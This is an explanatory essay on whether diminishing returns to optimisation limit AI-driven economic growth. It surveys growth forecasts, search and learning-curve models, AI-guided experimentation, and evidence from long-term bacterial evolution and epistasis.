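# Diminishing returns to optimisation, and whether they limit AI-driven growth

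## What is claimed for AI and what diminishing returns means

Optimisation means changing a process so that it scores better on some measure, such as cost, speed or output per worker. Returns to optimisation diminish when each further unit of effort yields a smaller gain than the last. A new runner takes minutes off a marathon time in the first months of training but only seconds in the tenth year. The pattern is familiar in biology, engineering and economics, and is now central to a debate about artificial intelligence. Some people expect economies to grow several times faster than any rich country has before, once machines can do much of the work of scientists and office staff. Others expect the gains to shrink over time, as the gains from earlier inventions did.

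### The range of forecasts

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years, a period that includes electrification, the car and the computer. Trend growth in income per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3%, according to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. This long record doesn't rule out faster growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that the growth of world output sped up a great deal over the last 10,000 years.

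Several people who build AI systems expect another acceleration soon. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects the best-known claims. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year; *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* (Ojha) describes an essay in which he suggested a sustained 10–20%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could bring growth of 30% a year and more. In a December 2025 post reported by ForkLog, Elon Musk predicted double-digit US growth "within 12 to 18 months", with triple digits possible in about five years. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to account for "economic doublings" when they think about the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean 100% growth a year, but the passage they quote doesn't specify how long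 a doubling would take, and three doublings in a decade would need only 23% a year.

The economists Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, mainly because of investment, demand and adoption. They call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they don't offer it as a forecast. They have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

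Anthropic's own economic modelling is more cautious than its chief executive's claims. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy in 2030 under three sets of assumptions, labelled modest, substantial and extreme. In the modest case, AI affects 4% of the economy's tasks and raises productivity on them by about 35%. In the extreme case, it performs almost half of today's cognitive work and more than doubles productivity where people use it. In the twelve months to the start of 2030, the economy grows by 2.4% in the modest case, 5.4% in the substantial case and 15.4% in the extreme case, against 2.0% without AI. Average growth from 2024 to 2030 is a little under 7% a year even in the extreme case.

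The team attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the model, says the extreme scenario would probably require rapid adoption and AI systems that improve their own successors. Some outside economists who read a draft thought that scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model underrated AI's effect on technological progress. Diane Coyle's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) compares 15.4% growth with the pace that took China from poverty to high technology in a quarter of a century. US growth in the internet boom of the late 1990s was around 5%.

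Most published forecasts are near the bottom of this range. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) tabulates fourteen of them, from March 2023 to September 2025. Twelve put AI's contribution at 2.8 percentage points a year or less, and the lowest, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 points. The two exceptions, at 18% and 30%, come from models in which machines come to do all or nearly all work within a few decades. Some entries refer to output and others to productivity, some cover Europe and others the United States or the world, and the two highest are total growth rates rather than additions to growth. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the model behind the 30% figure, has said that he doesn't expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years.

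The projected growth from AI depends a good deal on how autonomously it acts. In simulations for RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, an economy with autonomous AI agents grew on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that kept AI as a tool. The median difference was 2.6 points, so a minority of very fast runs pulls the average up. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance. They expected AI to become far more capable by 2030, but they expected output and productivity to stay close to their historical trends over that period.

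That combination of views is common, so people who doubt the growth forecasts often don't doubt the technology. Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI. They think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, and cite OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Use of AI lags well behind its capabilities. Only 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, according to the survey figures that Korinek and colleagues rely on, and their model assumes that people use it for a tenth of the work it could affect. An analysis of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models suggested that AI makes such tasks go about five times faster, but Korinek and colleagues assume gains of 35–57% for 2026, based on field trials and the experience of leading firms. In late 2026, the dispute is mostly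 about how AI's capabilities affect output, given everything else that output depends on.

### Output, productivity and marginal returns

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces for final use in a year. In the United States it is now more than $30 trillion. Growth forecasts normally refer to real GDP, which excludes the effect of price rises. They may mean either total GDP or GDP per person, and the difference matters because a growing population can raise the total without making anyone richer.

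A production function is a rule that gives output for any combination of inputs. The usual textbook form is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α sets how strongly output responds to capital. Economists commonly read it off capital's share of income, which is about 0.4 in the United States.

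Suppose A is 1 and capital and labour are both 100 units, so that output is 100. A second hundred units of capital adds 32 to output, a third adds 23 and a fourth adds 19, because more machines share the same workers. An input's marginal return is the gain from one more unit of it with the other inputs fixed, and the sequence 32, 23, 19 shows diminishing marginal returns in the strict textbook sense. Doubling capital and labour together would double output, so the gains shrink because labour is fixed, not because of capital itself.

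Better technology raises output from the same inputs. Economists can't observe A directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting α times the growth of capital and (1 − α) times the growth of labour from the growth of output. This gives the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of capital and labour. In the no-AI economy of Korinek and colleagues, TFP grows by 1% a year and accounts for half of all growth. In their extreme scenario, TFP growth reaches 7.3%, a little under half of the 15.4% growth. The rest comes from building up the capital stock, which ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI.

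Automation can change α. If machines could do every job, capital would no longer depend on a fixed supply of workers, α would rise to 1, and each new machine would add as much output as the one before. Economists call this special case the AK model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* identifies it as the root of several very high growth projections, including Davidson's. Davidson uses "explosive growth" for anything above 30% a year. In growth theory the phrase often means, more narrowly, growth whose rate keeps rising until the equations give infinite output at a finite date. An AK economy with unchanging technology grows fast but at a steady rate. To explode in the narrower sense, it also needs technology that improves faster as output grows.

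### Level effects and growth effects

Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how rich the economy will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Doubling output over 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6%. Because growth compounds, that difference of about 12 percentage points a year makes output five times as large by the end of the period.

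| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 | about 2,600 |
| 100% | 1 year | about 33,000 | about 1 billion |

After doubling in 15 years, output could keep growing at the same rate or slow down. Suppose that without AI the economy would grow at 2% a year, from 100 to 135 by year 15, and that with AI it grows at 4.7% a year and reaches 200. If AI has by then done what it can and growth falls back to 2%, output in year 30 is 269, against 181 without AI. The economy remains permanently 49% larger than it would have been. This is a level effect, a one-off rise in output after which growth returns to its earlier rate. If growth instead stays at 4.7%, output in year 30 is 400, and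 the lead over the no-AI economy keeps widening. This is a growth effect, a lasting rise in the growth rate. The two paths can be identical for the first 15 years, so a decade of fast growth would not show which one an economy is on.

Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek separated the level effect from the growth effect in a 2023 projection that Cunningham summarises. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work is 60% of the economy by value, output rises by 18%. They spread this level effect over ten years. They then added a growth effect of one percentage point a year, arguing that more productive researchers would permanently raise the growth rate of ideas and not just their level. On a baseline of 1.5% productivity growth, the level effect alone leaves output per worker about 59% higher after 20 years, and the two together leave it about 93% higher.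 Unlike the 18%, which is a simple multiplication, the extra percentage point depends on this assumption about research. A 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues makes the opposite assumption, that a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate.

### Four meanings of diminishing returns

People on both sides of the argument appeal to diminishing returns, often with different mechanisms in mind.

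Suppose a chemist screens compounds one after another with no clue to which will work best. The hundredth compound has one chance in a hundred of beating all those before it, and the thousandth has one in a thousand. These diminishing returns slow improvement but don't themselves limit how good the best compound can get. Each tenfold increase in the number of compounds tested brings about 2.3 new records on average, whether the increase is from ten to a hundred or from one million to ten million. Records therefore become rarer if a laboratory tests at a constant speed, but arrive at an even pace if its testing keeps growing tenfold every decade. A machine that makes testing ten times faster, once, brings about 2.3 extra records, but after a while new ones come no more often than they would have without it, so the machine has a level effect in the terms above.

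A physical ceiling is different because it caps the level that can be reached. An electric motor that turns 95% of its electricity into motion can improve by at most 5.3%, because it cannot put out more energy than it takes in. Extra effort close to the cap achieves almost nothing. But the cap applies only to the measure in question, and engineers who can't improve the motor may still find a way to do the job without one.

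A bottleneck elsewhere in the process also caps the level, but only for as long as the bottleneck lasts. The Gradient describes an imaginary economy that only writes articles and constructs buildings, and suggests that a hundredfold boost to writing might only double its size. If each activity takes half of all working time and people want the two in fixed proportion, total output rises to 1.98 times its original level, because each building still takes as long to construct as before. Infinitely fast writing would raise it to 2 times. But if construction also becomes ten times faster, output rises about eighteenfold. Computing is a real case. Jones observes that people now have access to 100 million times more transistors than their counterparts in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

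Some inputs cannot be hurried. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, so only three can run one after another in 15 years. More money and staff allow more trials to run side by side, but they don't shorten any of them. If each round of trials improves a treatment by 10%, the treatment gets better by 1.9% a year, and more intelligence applied between rounds can raise that rate only by making each round's improvement larger. The treatment can still keep improving indefinitely at that rate. The limit disappears if someone replaces the slow input. A blood test that predicted five-year survival after six months would allow ten times as many rounds, and the same 10% improvements would then compound to 21% a year. Data centres are a milder case, since Korinek and colleagues reckon that new computing capacity takes a year or two to build.

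## Why the best of many tries improves slowly

A chemist who screens compounds at random finds a new best compound less and less often. Likewise, a factory that tries random changes to its process and keeps those that cut costs sets new records less and less often. Statisticians treat this kind of search as a series of draws from a probability distribution, where only the best draw counts. How much each record improves on the last depends on how quickly good candidates become rarer towards the top of the distribution, called its tail.

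### The best of N draws

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) proves that, for almost any distribution, the share of all candidates that would beat the best of N draws is about 1/N, with some variation due to chance. A quick estimate of the best draw is therefore the value that only one candidate in N exceeds.

If quality varies evenly between 0 and 1, that value is 1 − 1/N, which approaches the upper bound as N grows. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), the tail shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), so the best draw is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. An exponential distribution has a tail of e^(−x) and a best draw of about ln N. In a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for incomes and city sizes, the share of candidates above x is x^(−α), and the best draw is about N^(1/α). This α measures how thin the tail is and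 is unrelated to the α in the production function.

| Distribution of quality | Average best of 1,000 | Average best of 1 million | Average best of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |
| Normal (standard deviations above average) | 3.2 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Exponential (average draw = 1) | 7.5 | 14.4 | 21.3 |
| Pareto with α = 2 (smallest draw = 1) | 56 | 1,770 | 56,000 |

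The formulas only approximate these averages. For a thousand normal draws, √(2 ln N) gives 3.7, while the actual average is 3.2, and the gap closes slowly as N grows.

Increasing the number of draws from a thousand to a million raises the best draw from a normal distribution by 1.6 standard deviations. Increasing it again to a billion takes a thousand times as many extra draws and adds only 1.2. In the Pareto case, each of these steps multiplies the best draw by about 32, because a new record is on average twice as good as the old one, however good the old one was. On average, a new record in the exponential case adds a fixed amount, and one in the bounded case closes half the remaining gap to the bound. Even the Pareto search has diminishing returns in the textbook sense, since doubling the best draw takes four times as many draws.

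It is hard to establish which tail real inventions have. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10% of the innovations or firms in their samples took between 48% and 93% of the financial returns. An exponential distribution would give the top 10% only 33%, while a Pareto distribution would match the data with α between about 1.0 and 1.5. But a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, can produce the same shares, and its best draw grows more slowly than that of any Pareto distribution. Returns depend on market size and timing as well as an invention's quality, so this evidence rules out very little about the technical search itself.

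### Learning curves as search

Manufacturers have long measured the results of such searches. Under Wright's law, named after Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production costs, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cost is therefore proportional to y^(−b), where y is the number of units made so far. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) fitted curves of this form to coal plants, ethanol, transistors and solar cells. They report that a typical doubling reduces cost to 80% of its previous level, which corresponds to b of about 0.32.

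At that typical rate, halving the cost takes 8.6 times as much cumulative production. A solar industry that followed it exactly and had made one gigawatt of cells would have to reach a total of 8.6 gigawatts to halve its costs and 74 to quarter them. If the industry makes the same amount every year, each doubling of the total takes longer than the last, so costs fall ever more slowly. But if cumulative production grows by 30% a year, costs fall by a steady 8% a year. Such steady growth also makes Wright's law hard to tell apart from a rule that other researchers have proposed for several technologies, in which costs simply fall with time.

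Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, derived the learning curve from random search, in which shop staff try techniques from a fixed population and adopt those that lower costs. Suppose the possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the current cost is c. A random technique has a probability c of being cheaper, and if it is cheaper, it halves the cost on average. The expected saving per trial is therefore c²/2. Once the cost has fallen tenfold, successes are ten times rarer and each saves a tenth as much, so the expected saving per trial is a hundredth of what it was. The average cost after t trials is exactly 1/(1 + t), which roughly halves with every doubling of trials once t is large.

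The theory also fits some facts that a pure power law misses. Improvement starts slowly. Going from one trial to two cuts the average cost by only a third, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 cuts it by half. Costs also fall irregularly and eventually stop falling.

A search for lower costs can keep producing the same percentage gains even though costs can't fall below zero. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then output per dollar, which is 1 divided by cost, has a Pareto distribution with α = 1. The bounded search for lower costs is therefore also a thick-tailed search for higher productivity. This is true only if some techniques cost almost nothing. If raw materials keep costs from falling below 0.1, output per dollar can never exceed 10, and the percentage gains shrink as costs approach 0.1.

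Costs fall too fast in Muth's simplest case, halving with each doubling, whereas factories typically cut them by 20%. McNerney and colleagues attribute the difference to dependence between parts. In their model, changing one component of a product forces changes in others, so d components change together. Each trial draws new costs for all d at random, and the firm keeps the change only if their combined cost falls. Once every component costs a tenth of its maximum, a standalone component has one chance in 10 of improving, while a cluster of three has one chance in 222. At a hundredth of the maximum, the chances are one in 100 and about one in 222,000.

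The exponent in Wright's law is b = 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component and equals 1 in these examples. Halving the cost then takes 2^d times as many trials. With three components in a cluster (d = 3), that is eight times as many, close to the 8.6 times of the typical learning curve. The total number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement, but a product with more components improves slowly for longer at the start.

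In real designs, some parts are harder to change than others. A component can improve through any redesign that includes it, so the smallest cluster it belongs to limits how fast it improves. The component whose smallest cluster is largest improves most slowly, and in time it accounts for most of the cost. McNerney and colleagues call the size of this cluster the design complexity. In one of their simulations it was four, and no other component needed a cluster larger than two. Costs stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply on the rare occasions when a trial improved this slowest component. A design with four equally slow components improved much more smoothly.

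If an engineer reduces a product's design complexity from four to two, halving its cost takes 4 times as many trials instead of 16 times as many. Extra trials can't change that multiple, since they only move the product further along the same curve. The model relates cost to the number of trials, while Wright's law relates it to the number of units made. McNerney and colleagues link the two by assuming one trial per unit. But a company that tests designs in simulation could learn without producing anything, so its cumulative production would be a poor guide to its costs.

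### Steady growth from search

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) applies the mathematics of search to a whole economy to explain why patenting had been roughly constant for forty years while research employment rose sharply. In the model, researchers draw new production techniques at random, and the best technique found so far for each good determines productivity. As the best techniques improve, better ones become harder to find, so it takes more researchers to produce the same number of breakthroughs.

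If the techniques come from a Pareto distribution, productivity's growth rate equals the growth rate of the accumulated number of draws, divided by α. When the number of draws grows by 4% a year and α is 2, productivity grows by 2% a year. With an exponential tail, the same 4% growth in draws adds a fixed amount to productivity each year, so productivity's growth rate falls towards zero. Jones (2004) says in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* that Kortum showed Pareto distributions are necessary for steady growth in models of this type.

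In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones found a way around that requirement. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, as Gutenberg's press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. If a recipe can include or leave out each of m ingredients, there are 2^m possible recipes, which is about a million for 20 ingredients and a billion for 30. With an exponential tail, the best of 2^m recipes has a productivity of about ln(2^m), or 0.69 × m. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and so adds about 0.69 to the best productivity, which therefore rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. If that number grows by 2% a year, productivity also grows by 2% with an exponential tail, but by 1% with a normal distribution. The number of ingredients can grow steadily in the long run only if the number of researchers grows too, which in this model requires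 a growing population.

The result still depends on the tail of the quality distribution, though it holds for many standard distributions. If quality is lognormal, combinations on this scale make growth speed up without limit. If quality follows the Gompertz distribution, which has a very thin tail, productivity rises by only a fixed amount each period.

Patent counts are a test of the two models. Kortum's model implies a constant flow of record-setting inventions, each a sizeable percentage improvement, while Jones's implies an exponentially growing flow of small ones. American inventors received around 40,000 patents in 1915, 1950 and 1985, consistent with Kortum's model, but 186,000 in 2019. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model the rise in all US patents, including those of foreign inventors, would have raised economic growth eightfold, which didn't happen.

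Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise, so Jones also uses a count of "breakthrough" patents, which other economists identified from the novelty and later influence of their text. These increased more than twentyfold over the century, but hardly at all between 1950 and 1980. The evidence favours small ideas, but less strongly than the raw patent figures suggest.

A more basic objection is that nobody can test 2^m recipes. A hundred ingredients make about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations, and one more ingredient doubles that number. Jones replies that people can dismiss most bad combinations immediately. He borrows the example of chicken ice cream from the economist George Akerlof, and notes that chess grandmasters often find the best move without searching billions of positions as a computer does. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the model. Researchers who can dismiss most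 recipes untested are predicting which ones deserve a test instead of drawing at random, so their progress depends on how well they predict.

### More draws, cheaper draws or better aim

AI could affect a search by making more draws possible, by making each draw cheaper, or by choosing candidates better than chance would.

The table above shows the gains from more draws. With normal tails, a laboratory that has tested a million compounds improves its best result by 1.2 standard deviations if it tests a thousand times as many. The gain can be large if the tail is thick. In Kortum's model with α = 2, a permanent thousandfold increase in research effort would eventually make productivity about 32 times what it would otherwise have been, without permanently raising its growth rate.

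When tests get cheaper, a firm can run more of them for the same money. Suppose a firm tests compounds whose quality is exponentially distributed, and each unit of quality is worth $1 million. The thousandth test adds a thousandth of a unit on average, so it is worth $1,000. If a test also costs $1,000, the firm should stop there. If AI and robots cut the price to $1, it should continue to the millionth test. It spends $1 million in both cases, and its best compound improves from 7.5 units to 14.4. Another thousandfold fall in price would add 6.9 units, a gain of less than half.

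The case for choosing better candidates to test comes mainly from Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023). In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, they object that Jones's model depends on exhaustively evaluating a potentially vast set of possibilities. In their own model, researchers predict each candidate design's probability of success and test the most probable first. They stop after a success, or when the next test costs more than it is likely to return. Traditionally the predictions come from theory or intuition. Agrawal and his colleagues argue that these are weak guides in much of biology, which has no equivalent of the predictive theories that earlier inventors drew from physics.

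Better prediction can make a search faster and more likely to succeed. Suppose a chemist uses intuition to pick 50 compounds, each with a 2% chance of success. Testing them in turn until one works succeeds 64% of the time and takes 32 tests on average. If an AI model instead picks 20 compounds with a 10% chance each, the search succeeds 88% of the time and takes about 9 tests. Better prediction can also reduce the number of candidates worth testing, because it rules out more of the poor ones.

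The gain is larger still when successes are extremely rare. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, consider a search through a billion molecules for the one that binds to a particular protein. A random test has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. If a generative model proposes molecules with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the search takes about a thousand tests on average. The saving depends on the model's success rate, which a laboratory can estimate by counting how many of the proposed candidates pass.

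Models can't guide every search well. Agrawal and colleagues repeat three conditions set out by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: the space of combinations must be too large to search exhaustively, there must be a clear measure of success, and there must be enough real or simulated data to train a model. The search for drug molecules often meets these conditions, and so does the prediction of protein shapes by DeepMind's AlphaFold. For questions with little data and no agreed measure of success, Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain essential for now.

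The cost of testing also limits the benefit. In the example of the 20 compounds, the chemist needs only 9 tests on average because she can stop at the first success. If each test takes years, she may have to run all 20 at once and pay for every one. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that faster tests and better predictions each make the other more valuable, and that AI's potential gains may not appear without heavy investment in testing capacity.

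Choosing more accurately which candidates to test can therefore avoid logarithmic returns in some searches, but not all. Suppose a program scores a million candidates whose true quality follows a bell curve, and the laboratory tests only the one with the highest score. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.7, the chosen candidate is on average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than the best of a thousand random tests. If the correlation is 0.9, it is 4.4 above. This gain is directly proportional to the correlation. But even a perfect program reaches only 4.9, the same as testing all million candidates. To do better, it has to score more candidates from the same distribution, and the improvement again depends on the logarithm of their number.

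A lasting escape from slow improvement requires more than accurate prediction on a fixed set of candidates. Prediction might provide one by making Jones's recipes usable. If a program could reliably rank all the combinations of m ingredients, each new ingredient would double the number of candidates it searches, and the best would improve in proportion to m. Alternatively, new knowledge might move the whole distribution of candidates upwards, much as mutation and selection do when each generation starts from the survivors of the last.

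Evenson and Kislev (1976) modelled this second possibility in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, where applied research searches a distribution that basic research shifts. When both continue at a constant level, the progress of basic knowledge determines the long-run pace of technology. More applied research only brings the techniques in use closer to what basic knowledge allows. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises the learning-curve models for ignoring this exchange between science and technology. On this view, an AI system that only picks better candidates for testing gives a one-off gain, while one that also advances basic science could raise the growth rate.

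*AI in Science* makes a more optimistic assumption. In its equation for the growth of knowledge, a lasting doubling of the success rate per test permanently doubles the growth rate, even with a constant number of scientists. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this form requires strong assumptions. In Kortum's model, the same kind of improvement again has only a level effect. If AI made every test worth ten random draws, productivity with α = 2 would end up about 3.2 times as high as otherwise. For growth to stay higher, the number of random draws each test is worth would have to keep rising at a steady percentage rate, for example from ten to a hundred to a thousand, for as long as the faster growth lasted.

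## Evolution as an optimiser

Natural selection, unlike random draws, builds on earlier gains, so one might expect it to keep improving organisms at the same rate for longer. Biologists have tested this on bacteria that have been evolving in a laboratory since 1988.

### Lenski's long-term experiment

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, laboratory staff move 1% of each population into a flask of fresh medium with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 generations. Food, temperature and routine stay the same. By 2025 the experiment had reached 82,000 generations, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

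Every 500 generations the staff freeze samples that can be revived later. This lets researchers mix evolved bacteria with their ancestors in one flask and count both before and after they grow. Fitness is the evolved strain's growth rate divided by the ancestor's. At a fitness of 1.5, the evolved bacteria double three times while the ancestors double twice.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) used such contests to follow fitness over 50,000 generations. It rose in steps at first, as single mutations with large effects spread through a population, and then more and more slowly. The team fitted two curves to the average. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution*, give both equations, where w is fitness and t is the number of generations:

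Curve with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007 × t/(t + 4431)

Power law: w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.095

| Generation | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1 million | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The two curves are almost the same for the first 20,000 generations, but the power law has no upper limit, while the other curve can never exceed a fitness of 1.70. The power law fitted the data much better. When the team fitted both curves to the early generations only, the power law also predicted later fitness accurately, while the other curve consistently underestimated it.

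The power law has the same form as Wright's law for manufacturing costs. Each doubling of the number of generations raises fitness by about 7%, so fitness keeps rising, but more and more slowly. On this curve, the bacteria would grow twice as fast as their ancestor after about 286,000 generations, or 118 years of daily transfers. Even the growth rates predicted for millions of generations ahead are ones that some bacteria already reach in ideal conditions.

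Lenski and his colleagues tested the prediction by running more than 1,100 further contests with bacteria from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Fitness had risen in all nine populations they could test. The average gain over those 20,000 generations was 5.1%, whereas the power law predicted 3.9% and the curve with a ceiling predicted 1.3%. The results showed no sign of a ceiling, though they don't rule out one much higher than 1.70.

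*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) recalculated fitness from the 50,000-generation data as an advantage per day instead of per generation. The long-term trend was the same, but the ranking of the populations changed at almost every time point.

### Fisher's geometric model

The statistician Ronald Fisher's 1930 geometric model of adaptation offers one explanation for the slowdown. It represents an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, such as cell size or the amount of an enzyme. The environment has a single best combination of traits, the optimum, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism a short way in a random direction and helps only if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

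Suppose there are 25 traits and every mutation moves the organism by 0.2 units. At a distance of 1 from the optimum, 31% of mutations help. That falls to 16% at a distance of 0.5, 2% at 0.25, and less than one in a million at 0.125. Within 0.1 of the optimum, no mutation of this size can help, because even a step straight towards the optimum overshoots and ends up further away.

In general, suppose a mutation has length r, the organism has n traits and the optimum is at distance d. The share of mutations that help is then roughly the fraction of a bell curve lying more than r√n/(2d) standard deviations above the average. Quadrupling the number of traits therefore reduces this share about as much as halving the distance to the optimum. McNerney and colleagues found something similar in manufactured products, where a component improves more slowly if changing it forces changes in many others.

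Helpful mutations also bring smaller gains near the optimum. Biologists often assume that the logarithm of fitness falls with the square of the distance from the optimum. Moving from a distance of 1 to 0.9 then gains 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while moving from 0.2 to 0.1 gains only 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Smaller mutations still help fairly often. At a distance of 0.125, about a third of mutations of length 0.02 are helpful, but the best of them gains less than 0.005. Fitness can therefore keep improving for a long time through small changes. If the optimum is fixed, however, fitness must eventually approach a ceiling, which the power law doesn't have.

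### The same mutation in a fitter organism

Epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. With diminishing-returns epistasis, a mutation that helps a poorly adapted organism helps a fitter one less. Fisher's model predicts this. Suppose fitness falls with the square of a trait's distance from its optimum. The trait is 0.3 units too low, and two mutations each raise it by 0.2. Either one alone leaves it 0.1 too low, so fitness rises by 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. Adding the other leaves it 0.1 too high, which is just as far from the optimum, so fitness doesn't change.

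Chou, Chiu and colleagues (2011), in *Diminishing Returns Epistasis Among Beneficial Mutations Decelerates Adaptation*, tested for this effect directly. They took a bacterium that feeds on methanol and replaced part of its metabolism with a pathway from another species, which cut its growth rate to a third. Eight populations then evolved for 600 generations, and their fitness rose by 67% on average. The team found nine mutations in a bacterium from the fittest line and sorted them into four groups, three with a single mutation and one with the other six. They built all 16 combinations of the four groups and measured the fitness of each.

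Each group was helpful in every combination, and gave the ancestor a 10% to 51% advantage on its own. But three of the four helped less in fitter bacteria. Overproducing the foreign proteins lowered fitness by about 14%, and these three groups reduced that loss. If a mutation removes two-thirds of a 14-point loss, fitness rises by about 9 points. A second mutation that removes two-thirds of the remaining loss adds only about 3. The fourth group didn't affect this loss, and its benefit stayed much the same. When Chou and colleagues modelled benefits and losses separately, they explained 97% of the variation in fitness between combinations. A model in which each mutation multiplied fitness by a fixed factor explained 64%.

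*Negative epistasis between beneficial mutations in an evolving bacterial population* (Khan, Lenski and others, 2011) studied combinations of the first five mutations to take over one of Lenski's populations. Four of them gave a smaller advantage in fitter bacteria, and the fifth gave a larger one. *Diminishing-returns epistasis among random beneficial mutations in a multicellular fungus* (Schoustra, Hwang and others, 2016) used Fisher's model to predict the pattern of diminishing returns and found it in a test on 108 strains of a mould.

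Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues (2014), in *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity*, let 64 closely related yeast strains evolve and sequenced 104 of their descendants. A strain's starting genes had no detectable influence on which mutations it later acquired, but its starting fitness strongly predicted how fast it improved. Even mutations with unrelated functions reduced one another's benefits. The explanation for the methanol bacteria, that two mutations fix the same fault, does not easily account for this.

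A slowing fitness curve doesn't prove epistasis. If ten mutations are available, and each raises fitness by a fixed amount from 1% to 10% whatever other mutations the organism has, the most valuable ones tend to spread first and later gains are smaller. Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, consider this depletion as a rival explanation for Lenski's results. Putting the same mutation into many strains can separate the two explanations, because the supply of mutations then plays no part. *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness* did this with two gene deletions that protect yeast from arsenic compounds. Its tests on 464 strains support diminishing-returns epistasis as the main reason fitter strains adapted more slowly.

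Closeness to an optimum probably doesn't fully explain the epistasis itself. In Fisher's model, a given step away from the optimum does less damage to an organism that starts close to it. But *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* cites experiments in which harmful mutations reduce fitness more in fitter organisms, possibly because these organisms have more genes that work well together, so a random change can disrupt more. Apparent epistasis also depends on how fitness is measured. In Fink and Manhart's simulations, the effects of two mutations that shorten the bacteria's daily start-up delay add up exactly if fitness is measured as an advantage per day, but seem to reinforce each other if it is measured as an advantage per generation.

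### Why most enzymes are far from perfect

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. An enzyme can't process molecules faster than they drift into it, a ceiling called the diffusion limit. A few enzymes come close to it. *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme* (Bar-Even et al., 2011) found that, after billions of years of evolution, the typical enzyme still falls short of the limit by a factor of a thousand or more.

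Weak selection is one explanation. Suppose one enzyme's reaction accounts for 1% of the time a cell needs to divide. Doubling the enzyme's speed shortens that time by 0.5%. After ten doublings, the next one saves only five parts in a million. In a population of 100,000, chance has more influence than an advantage that small, so the enzyme stops improving even though it could still get faster. The review *Epistasis* describes a simulation of *E. coli* metabolism in which growth also levelled off as mutations accumulated. The suggested reason is that improving one enzyme stops helping once another enzyme in the same pathway limits growth.

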